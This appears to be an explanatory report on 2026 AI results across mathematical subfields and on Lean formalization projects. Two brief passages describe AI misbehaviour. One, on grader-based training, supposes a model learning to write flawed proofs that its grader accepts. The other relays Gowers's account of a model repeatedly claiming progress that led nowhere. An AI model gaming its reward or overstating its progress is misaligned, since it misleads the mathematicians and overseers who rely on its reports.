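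OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a second landmark in analysis, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed a day later. The theorem implies two other central conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

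### Theoretical computer science

The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles made of many constraints. Each constraint links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value the other must have. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from those in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

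The conjecture matters because many other results depend on it. One concerns the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. A simple algorithm always finds a set at most twice as large as the smallest, and OpenAI's model proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. It proved a similar limit for splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. It also proved both limits directly, without using the conjecture.

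The same release includes a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the class it can solve with that much memory if it may also flip coins and occasionally be wrong. Since the two classes are equal, a computer with this much memory can solve the same problems without coin flips.

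The release also contains a faster method for multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers, and OpenAI's model lowered the best known exponent to 9/4. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), OpenAI announced on November 24 that 9/4 is the exact value, so no method can have a lower exponent.

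Pagel also lists an October disproof by OpenAI of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. The disproof does not settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still too slow to count as quick.

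### Algebra, geometry, topology and mathematical physics

In algebra, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions in July 2026 and found a non-sofic group in August, before any of the landmark results in analysis. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included the group along with results in geometry, coding theory, circuit complexity and operator algebras. AI had therefore already produced advances in several subfields two months before the October release.

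A landmark in geometry, the construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, came at about the same time. A complex structure is a consistent way to describe every small region of a space with complex numbers. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, names the construction in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026) as a favorite example of an important problem solved by AI. He wrote this in August, so the result is no later than that.

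The topology result came later, in six papers dated December 4. In them, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere point by point without tearing, but every such matching has a crease or corner somewhere. The model proved the main result in Lean.

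Topology's late date and algebra's early one both fit o3-mini's exam scores, which were low in geometry and topology. But the sphere result from August is in geometry, which shared that low score. With so few landmark results to compare, the agreement between exams and research could easily be a coincidence. Topology's result may also have come late because nobody gave a strong model the right problem earlier.

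In mathematical physics, OpenAI released a proof on October 26 that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The result is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero.

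### Famous problems that remained open

According to a November 2026 report by Yam News, four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still at least partly open:

- **P versus NP**, in theoretical computer science.
- **The mass gap**, the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem.
- **The Hodge conjecture**, in algebraic geometry, about which features of a shape come from smaller shapes that polynomial equations define.
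- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture**, in number theory, about how to tell how many rational solutions certain cubic equations have.

OpenAI had published partial results on the last two. It cut most of its September attempts short, so the fact that these problems are still open is weak evidence of how hard they are for AI. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture also shows that a subfield's most famous problem can be solved while another of its central problems stays open.

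### Landmarks and everyday research

Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel counted 13 famous problems that people claimed to have solved in 2026, all with AI. From 2015 to 2025 there were about three such claims a year, none with AI. The increase is about fourfold, much less than Binder's estimate of 50 times the normal pace. Pagel's count covers far fewer problems over the whole year, while Binder's estimate is for the most recent six months. One of Pagel's 13 is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is not a mathematical proof.

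Pixton's notes, written a year apart, are a rare record of how much AI helps a mathematician in an ordinary week, which neither figure shows. In August 2025, *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025) found that models could do most algebraic geometry homework and were useful for writing code, searching the literature and formatting documents, but not for finding proofs. Any line of a model's proof could contain a hidden mistake. In one proof, the argument for even *n* relied on *n*/2 being odd, which is false when *n* is a multiple of 4, such as 4 or 8.

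By August 2026, Pixton was using models fairly often but doubted that they sped up the research by more than about 15%. The models had become good at checking whether a statement had a simple proof or an obvious flaw. They were still poor at explaining papers and had not been particularly useful for solving the problems Pixton cared about. One model produced a four-step proof. The first step contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect arguments. Pixton spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument without the model.

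The small speedup makes sense because coding and literature searches were never a large part of Pixton's work, and the main bottleneck is Pixton's own understanding of the mathematics. If AI did an eighth of someone's work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the person would work only about 14% faster overall.

The type of question also matters. Pixton often wants "a good formula for X" or a nice description of an object, rather than a proof or disproof of a fixed statement. He finds that models have trouble with these open-ended tasks. Nearly all the landmarks above began with a precise statement that someone else had written. So a subfield where much of the work is finding the right statement could have landmark results while most of its researchers notice little change.

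Pixton is describing one person's experience and expects others' to vary a lot. The 2026 notes also predate GPT-6 Astra's public release and the results of September and October, so 15% may already be too low.

### Why there are no success rates by subfield

Success rates would be a better way to compare subfields, but nobody has published the data needed to calculate them. Epoch reports FrontierMath scores by tier rather than by subfield. Even if it split the Tier 4 scores by subfield, each score would be based on only a handful of problems.

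Of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release, *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 in theoretical computer science (11%) and 37 in combinatorics (10%). It also lists 26 from logic, quantum computing and other areas, but these are a selection, not totals for those fields. About four-fifths of the release is therefore outside the two subfields where one might expect AI to be strongest.

These shares are close to what we would expect if the model did about equally well in every subfield. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking made by language models, assigns 57 of its 500 problems (11%) to theoretical computer science and 34 (7%) to combinatorics and discrete geometry. Number theory and arithmetic geometry have 117, and geometry and topology have 73. But the ranking only covers important problems that were open, and OpenAI may have chosen its 4,000 problems in quite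 different proportions.

Outsiders can't calculate success rates from these counts without a breakdown of the 4,000 by subfield. If 400 of them were in combinatorics, the 37 groups would mean a success rate of about 9%, the same as for the release as a whole. If 1,500 were, the rate would be 2.5%, and combinatorics would be one of the model's weaker subjects.

ProofAtlas is a partial substitute because it keeps each edition's ranking fixed. Anyone can later calculate the share of problems solved in each subject, but can't tell how many of them AI attempted.

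## Problems that ask for an object and problems that ask for a proof

Without success rates for each subfield, anyone explaining the uneven progress has to work from individual results. One proposed cause is that a single checkable object can settle some questions, while others need a general proof. Combinatorics and number theory have many questions of the first kind, while analysis and topology rely more on general arguments. If this were the main cause, AI should have produced results in combinatorics and number theory well before it did in other subfields.

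### AlphaEvolve: search guided by a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is one of the purest examples of machine search. A person supplies the problem and a program that gives any proposed object a numerical score. A language model then writes a short program that produces an object. AlphaEvolve runs the program, scores the result and stores both. It shows the model some of the best programs so far, asks for modified versions, scores their results, and repeats the process many times. Most changes lower the score, and AlphaEvolve discards them.

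In the grid problem described earlier, where no three points may form an isosceles triangle, an arrangement's score can be its number of points, or zero if it breaks the rule. If the best program so far places 108 points, a small change might let it place 109. The model edits a program instead of a list of points, so a person can sometimes read the winning program, see the pattern in it and extend that pattern to larger grids.

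In November 2025 Tao and three co-authors reported that AlphaEvolve had improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems they tried it on, or about a third. This rate is not directly comparable to the 0.6% of open Erdős problems that Aletheia newly solved two months later, because the 67 problems had to suit the method and beating a record is easier than solving a problem.

The loop also depends on near misses being informative. A program that places 108 points is a good start toward one that places 109, but nobody has a reliable way to score a partial proof.

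### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point, such as (*x*, *y*, *z*), and uses polynomials to calculate a new point. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone within a small enough region. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, states that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the map completely. If so, such a map could never send two different points to the same place.

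The conjecture was on a list of 18 problems for the 21st century that Stephen Smale drew up in 1998, as Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* recounts. On July 19, 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. richardaragon (2026), in *One Tiny Map*, reproduces the formula:

$$F(x,y,z)=\big((1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)$$

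The Jacobian determinant of *F* is −2 at every point, but *F* has no inverse because it sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0).

The two points can be checked by hand in a minute. At the first, *xy* is 0, and the three coordinates are −16 + 16 = 0, 2, and 0. At the second, *xy* is −1, so every term containing 1 + *xy* disappears, and the coordinates are 0, −1 + 3 = 2, and 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The determinant takes more algebra, but it is routine for a computer. The same map also settles every higher dimension, because one can add extra coordinates and leave them unchanged.

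Verification was correspondingly quick. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had confirmed the result by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it independently in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. They note that Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement. They also note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

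Finding the map is much harder. *F* has degree 7, and three polynomials of degree up to 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and some of *F*'s coefficients are outside that range. Only 16 of the 360 are nonzero, which is why the formula fits in a social media post, but the conjecture doesn't indicate which 16, so blind search would never have found the map. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) suggests that the model combined a learned intuition with extensive computation.

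The map was probably easier to find than one would guess from the 87 years, because mathematicians spent much of that time trying to prove the conjecture. Someone who believes a statement has little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample. If none exists, asking a model to look for one wastes only computing time, so it is a practical way to test conjectures that experts believe.

### Objects that need a proof of their own

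Two of the ten results OpenAI announced on August 1 also assert that something exists, but no short program could confirm either.

The first is a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Solving the problem therefore requires both a description of a group and a proof that covers infinitely many cases, because it must rule out every good imitation on finite sets of every size.

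The second concerns multicolor Ramsey numbers. Every two of *n* points are joined by a link, and each link is given one of *k* colors. If *n* is large enough, some triangle must have all its sides the same color, and the Ramsey number is the smallest *n* for which this is unavoidable. With two colors it is 6. Five points can avoid such a triangle if the sides of a pentagon are one color and its diagonals the other. OpenAI's model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number, such as 10 or 1,000, raised to the power *k*. A computer can check one coloring, but the theorem requires colorings for arbitrarily large *k* and a proof that none of them contains a single-colored triangle.

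In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) calls the existence of a non-sofic group one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. He had not necessarily expected to see the Ramsey problem solved in his lifetime. He had once worked on an equivalent problem, which is to find the smallest number of triangle-free networks that together contain every link among *n* points. A simple construction uses log₂ *n* networks, and the pentagon coloring reduces this to 2 log₅ *n*, about 14% fewer. The new theorem implies that any fixed fraction of log *n*, however small, is enough once *n* is large enough.

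Some problems that ask for an object have no generator–verifier gap, because checking a candidate is also hard. For example, to confirm that any serious candidate for a non-sofic group really is non-sofic, mathematicians would have to prove a hard theorem.

### Gowers's analysis

When Gowers published his essay on August 12, 2026, AI's most famous results were almost all counterexamples. He had in mind the group, the Ramsey bound, and the Jacobian and unit-distance conjectures. Gowers argues that a special skill of language models at finding counterexamples does not explain this pattern, because "counterexample" is too vague a category.

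It is too broad to define a counterexample as anything that disproves a statement about all objects of some type. Vinogradov's theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This means there is a number *N* such that every odd number from *N* on is the sum of three primes. The theorem therefore disproves the statement that no number has this property, so *N* would count as a counterexample under that definition. Nobody would call it one, because the work lies in proving that these odd numbers are sums of three primes.

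Gowers compares this with a 1981 result by Gluskin about normed spaces, which are spaces with a rule for measuring length. The Banach–Mazur distance between two such spaces is how much distortion is needed to turn one into the other. In *n* dimensions it is at most *n*, and Gluskin showed that some pairs of spaces come within a constant factor of that limit. Written in symbols, the two results have nearly the same form: there is a number such that, for every *n* in some range, certain objects exist. Yet mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a theorem and Gluskin's as an example. Vinogradov's difficulty was making the primes add up to *n*, whereas Gluskin could trivially choose spaces of dimension *n* and the difficulty was finding two that are far apart.

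A general statement can also be reworded as an existence statement without changing the mathematics. "Every *x* has a suitable *y*" is equivalent to "there is a rule that gives a suitable *y* for each *x*". Proofs can also involve searching for objects. Someone proving a statement by induction may need to find a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one step to the next. If models were especially good at existence questions as such, they should also be good at proving general theorems.

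Whether people say "example" or "counterexample" also depends on what they believed beforehand. OpenAI's paper has a section called "A counterexample to the soficity conjecture", but Gowers doubts that many experts, if any, strongly believed that every group was sofic. Many did expect the Ramsey numbers to grow only exponentially. The new bound was a counterexample for them, but not for Gowers, who had weakly expected it. Past opinion doesn't change how hard an object is to find, but it affects how many people have looked for it.

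Gowers's own explanation is that models clearly know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. This favors problems that can be solved by trying lots of fairly standard ideas until one works. People should do better where the solver has to dig deeper into a problem before its solution becomes apparent. As evidence, Gowers mentions that experts were often amazed by AI solutions at first, then found on closer inspection that the approach was not all that novel and that a suitable expert with the right small hint could have found it quite easily.

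Some ways of looking for an example suit this style better than others. Gowers lists eight:

| Method | How it works | Gowers's guess about models |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Test standard examples one after another | Well suited |
| Combination | Build new objects from standard ones, for instance with products or limits | No specific guess |
| Metavariables | Leave the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and note what it would need | Needs judgment |
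| Proving the opposite | Try to show that no example exists, and use the obstacles as clues | Needs judgment |
| Successive approximation | Guess, work out what went wrong, and guess again | Needs judgment |
| Just do it | Build the object in stages, meeting one more requirement at each | Well suited |
| Random choice | Show that a randomly chosen object has a chance of working | Well suited, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
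| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail form a negligible set | Well suited |

Gowers calls this judgment a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. Suppose each step of an argument offers ten options. A five-step argument has 100,000 possible paths, which a fast system can explore. A twelve-step argument has a trillion, but a mathematician who can reliably discard eight of the ten options at each step has only 4,096 to consider.

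In Gowers's experience, ChatGPT's 5.6 Pro model often proposed approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also report that it had reduced a question to a narrower one, which sounded like progress until it had happened five times and led nowhere. Gowers thought models might develop a sense of which approaches are worth pursuing within a year or two, simply as a result of training. But he also thought they might not, because a system that can try millions of dead ends has little need to learn to avoid them.

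This is hard to test, because an idea that looks deep may come from a paper the model has read. Gowers suggests giving carefully designed problems to weaker models with limited exposure to the literature, and looking at what the problems they solve have in common. For the strongest models, a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. That problem asks how large a set of points can be if no three of them lie on a line. The 2016 proof greatly improved on the earlier bounds, using a method utterly different from anything Gowers had thought of trying.

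### The October and November results

Of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release, 78 (21%) were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, who describe most of the others as general proofs. This suggests that models can do much more than find counterexamples. It doesn't contradict Gowers, whose observation was about the most notable results.

We also can't tell from the 21% whether counterexamples are easier for AI than proofs. If 400 of the roughly 4,000 problems were false statements with a counterexample to find, the model found one for about 20% of them and made progress on only 8% of the rest. If 1,000 were, the rates would be 8% and 10%, and counterexamples would be slightly harder. The share also depends on what counts as a counterexample, as Gowers warned. A faster way to multiply matrices is an object, but few people would call it a counterexample.

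The famous results since August are more informative. The Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture are general statements, and AI proved both within 100 days of Gowers's essay. His observation that AI's strongest theorems mostly fell short of its strongest counterexamples was soon out of date. He had expected something like this, and wrote that the essay would be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026.

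Objects were still common among the landmarks. In five of the eight subfields compared earlier (combinatorics, analysis, algebra, geometry and topology), the first landmark was an object, such as a set of points, a fluid flow that breaks down or an exotic sphere. Mathematical physics could be a sixth, since OpenAI's Yang–Mills result establishes that a theory with certain properties exists, though most people would call that result a theorem.

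The difference between objects and proofs does little to explain the order in which AI reached the subfields. Topology's landmark result came last even though it was an object, and number theory's was a general theorem. The earliest publishable result, Ryu's from October 2025, was a proof that a method always converges. A simple program also couldn't have checked a fluid flow or an exotic sphere and guided a search toward it. Easy checking does explain AlphaEvolve's records and part of the Jacobian result, and it helped determine which results became famous quickly. People confirmed the Jacobian map overnight, whereas OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long.

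Part of Gowers's account still holds. Later results strengthen his argument that logical form is the wrong thing to look at, because models turned out to be good at general proofs too. His suggestion that models succeed by trying many known ideas is also still plausible. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of primes).

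His doubts about judgment look weaker. There are many ways to go wrong when searching for a long proof that draws on several advanced theories, and speed alone is unlikely to be enough to find one. The Riemann hypothesis is an imperfect test, because Alpöge is an expert number theorist and may have supplied some of the judgment. The local smoothing proof is better evidence, since OpenAI credits its model with finding it. Specialists will have to decide whether either proof is as surprising as the cap-set solution.

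### Elliptic curve ranks and the limits of search

Number theory also has problems where an object is easy to check but finding one does little to answer the underlying question. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*. Number theorists want to find its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. They can construct new rational points from known ones by drawing lines through the known points and reflecting the points where those lines meet the curve again. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions, so a curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points. Curves of high rank are very hard to find, according to Quanta Magazine, and nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum.

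The record stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) outlines the search. Elkies and Klagsbrun started with the same surface that had produced the rank-28 curve. It can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves, nearly all of which have at least 17 independent points. They used a sieve to pick out the slices most likely to have a high rank, then searched those for further points. On the record curve they found 12 more.

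On August 20, 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with an internal version of Claude, posted a curve of rank at least 30, and three days later one of rank at least 31. Both know the subject well, but Bischoff (2026), in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, reports that they used a relatively simple prompt. By October 17, Elkies and Klagsbrun, now working with Samuel Li, had retaken the record, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the curve and 32 independent points on it, so anyone can check that its rank is at least 32.

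The record rank had risen by three in about two months, whereas the previous increase of one had taken 18 years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a weekly column on mathematics and AI, attributes the new records to AI-assisted searches with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* had set rank 30 as a challenge for AI. Because such curves are so hard to construct, Epoch had hoped that a solution would come from a useful new idea, and by that standard the result was a disappointment. Epoch rates the problem "moderately interesting", the lowest of its four tiers.

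More searching may not go much further. Elkies and Klagsbrun (2020) ran a vastly larger search than any before, on elliptic curves with extra symmetry, and beat the old records by at most one. They found only a handful of curves with the new record ranks, and took this as a sign that ranks might eventually stop growing. The three quick gains of 2026 are some evidence against this, since they suggest that progress had been slow partly because people could do so little searching.

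To answer the question, someone has to prove either that no curve exceeds some rank or that ranks grow without limit. Search results can't establish either one. If nobody finds a curve of rank 33, there may be none, or the search may have been too small or in the wrong place. Even if somebody finds one, 33 could still be the maximum.

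## Computer-checked proof and how much of each subfield it covers

Another proposed cause of the uneven progress is that AI does best where a computer can check proofs. Lean can in principle check proofs from any subfield, but those proofs build on definitions and theorems already in Lean, and Mathlib has far more of these for some subfields than for others. If this matters much, AI should have progressed earlier in the subfields that Mathlib covers well.

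### From a conjecture to an accepted proof

Formalizing a theorem starts with writing its statement, which is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where zero is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

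The code can also state something true but different from what the paper claims. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, around 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. (OpenAI never claimed otherwise.)

A statement in Lean can use only terms that someone has already defined there. The Riemann hypothesis needs the zeta function at points where the usual infinite sum for it doesn't converge, so someone had to construct the extended function first. In *Riemann zeta*, Loeffler (2023) announced a construction of about 800 lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the larger project that followed, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. When Levent Alpöge released the proof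 in November 2026, its statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.

The theorems that the proof relies on but Mathlib lacks come next. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the Riemann hypothesis proof. The rest built tools for that argument, including many well-established theories that had never been in Mathlib.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. To check that the proof is valid, the communities used several independent checkers as well as Lean's own kernel, since any one program could have a bug. A formal proof, which assumes set theory, shows that two of these checkers never accept an invalid argument.

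Compiling the code took 21 hours on a powerful machine, according to Jay. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

### What thin coverage costs

Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. In November 2026, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, in algebraic geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof. It needed them because Mathlib still lacked some of the necessary definitions, such as the cycle class map, which connects the smaller shapes inside a space to the space's overall structure. Anyone checking the statement has to understand those definitions, since a mistake in one could turn it into a different conjecture.

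Proofs have the same problem. Carleson's theorem, in analysis, states that if a function meets a mild condition, the waves that make it up sum to it at almost every point. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that 28 contributors wrote 35,000–40,000 lines of Lean to prove a general version of the theorem. They had to supply many of the basics of harmonic analysis, the study of such waves.

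Tests that use Lean favor well-covered subjects too. A conjecture was eligible for FrontierMath Erdős only if it could be stated using Mathlib's definitions, with short additions at most. Of the 68 statements, 50 already existed in formal form and 18, about a quarter, had to be written. Since any additions had to be short, those 18 were missing mostly because nobody had got around to writing them, not because Mathlib lacked the theory.

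### How much Mathlib covers

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in Mathlib's 7,563 files as of February 2026. Rothgang's figures for August are 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. The two counts may follow different rules, so the difference between them does not reliably measure growth.

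Mathlib's contributors have no reliable figures for how much of each subfield the library covers. Wang (2025), in *What is not yet in mathlib?*, a discussion among Lean users, complains of "extreme variation across subfields" and says that mathematicians find it hard to tell what the library contains. Contributors track a list of more than 1,000 named theorems from Wikipedia, but Michael Rothgang, who maintains the list, warned that it doesn't represent research mathematics and may have too much elementary geometry and number theory. Calculating the percentage of topology or analysis covered would also require a complete list of the definitions that subfield needs, which nobody has.

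Counting the items filed under each subject wouldn't solve this, because a theorem filed under number theory may depend heavily on algebra and analysis. A gap in one subject can therefore hold up work in several others. Li and colleagues found that 50.9% of the links between declarations cross from one namespace (a group of related names, often on one topic) to another.

A quiz on 23 well-known theorems in Rothgang's August talk gives a rough idea of how far formalization had got. As far as Rothgang knew, only three had no formal proof: Fermat's Last Theorem and two theorems about the dynamics of maps from a circle to itself. Most of the 23 are textbook results, so the quiz shows good coverage of standard material but is weak evidence of how much current research has been formalized.

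### Training with and without a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. Lean can score proofs automatically by accepting or rejecting them. A model can therefore practice on millions of problems without anyone reading its answers, and it gets no reward for an argument that only sounds convincing.

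AlphaProof, which produced most of Google DeepMind's olympiad result in 2024, learned this way. A language model translated many ordinary problems into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. Mistranslations did little harm, because a wrongly translated problem is still a valid exercise. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the contest problems, which is partly why it took days. The *Nature* paper on this work was published in November 2025, according to Lean's news page.

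Later systems used more of the information Lean provides. *AI for Mathematics: 2025–2026 Digest*, an online collection of news summaries, describes BFS-Prover, which the Chinese company ByteDance announced in February 2025. Its developers repeatedly trained it on its own successful proofs and used feedback from Lean's compiler to teach it which steps to prefer. In the winter of 2025–26, AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

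This kind of training needs problems written in Lean. A subfield whose basic definitions are not in Lean has few such problems, so a model trained only with Lean should be weaker there.

Ordinary-language proofs have no automatic checker. One workaround is to train a model on problems with known final answers and hope that better reasoning comes with more correct answers. Another is to train a second model as a grader, a method the Chinese company DeepSeek published in November 2025 with its model DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeek trained the grader to reproduce experts' marks on a set of proofs, and used another model to check whether the faults the grader reported were real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for earning high marks and for assessing its own work accurately.

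Such a grader is less reliable than Lean, and the model it trains may learn to write flawed proofs that it accepts. But it doesn't need Mathlib, so it can grade proofs in topology and number theory equally well if it has learned enough about both. Both gold-medal models at the 2025 olympiad wrote in ordinary language and outscored AlphaProof, which shows that models can do very well without Lean.

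Models can also use Lean while working on a new problem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results. Claude formalizes parts of an argument to test whether it is on the right track, much as it might run a numerical experiment. Companies disclose little about how they trained the models behind the landmark results of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of that training used Lean.

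### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Autoformalization was still unreliable in spring 2026. In May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result was full of errors. Claude then formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, from August 7 to 17. Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalize it since 2024 and had expected the work to take years.

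Dozens of Claude agents worked from a shared map of theorems and their dependencies. Each agent chose a theorem, proved it in Lean and made it available to the others. Earlier attempts without this map had failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. People occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

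The agents finished the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient of the proof, on the evening of the fifth day, though even their own plan that morning had allowed another one to three weeks.

The final proof uses about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Producing it took about six billion output tokens, at least 6,000 times the limit for a standard attempt at a FrontierMath problem. A model can therefore fill large gaps in Mathlib, but it needs far more tokens than a typical test allows.

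The proof also extended Mathlib's coverage less than one might expect from its size. Claude proved several deep theorems only in the special cases it needed, and most of the code is not yet in a form that could be merged into Mathlib. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

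On November 9, Anthropic researchers announced that the same job now took 30 hours, about a ninth of the earlier time. The August proof was public by then, so the comparison is fair only if the agents could not use that proof.

Serious formalization is now also possible on smaller budgets. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes.

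### Finite simple groups and algebraic geometry

The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which put the proof into Lean in 24 days.

Formalizing a proof on this scale requires correcting the literature as well as translating it. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record, along with many minor errors. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different route around it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

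The classification also shows how hard it can be to trust a statement. Its essential definitions take around 5,600 lines, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considered the proof by far the strongest evidence that they were right. If the list left out a simple group, for instance, the statement would be false and could not be proved in Lean.

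Axiom's next release filled a gap covering a whole subfield. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a Lean version of a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of modern algebraic geometry. The Lean version is not part of Mathlib, but people and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs. Mathlib's coverage is therefore becoming a less reliable guide to the formalized mathematics a model can use.

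### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis proof had 175,187 files, compared with 8,322 in Mathlib, and only one of the proof's files contained comments. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but this would have removed about 8% at most, and the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a short version rewritten with Claude. Rubinstein (2026) checked the original and the rewritten version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

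| Formalization | Time taken | Lines of Lean | Size relative to Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million | 5 times |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million | 17 times |
| Stacks Project | not stated | 16 million | 6 times |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | not stated | 17.4 million | 7 times |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact | under a week | 76,000 | 3% |

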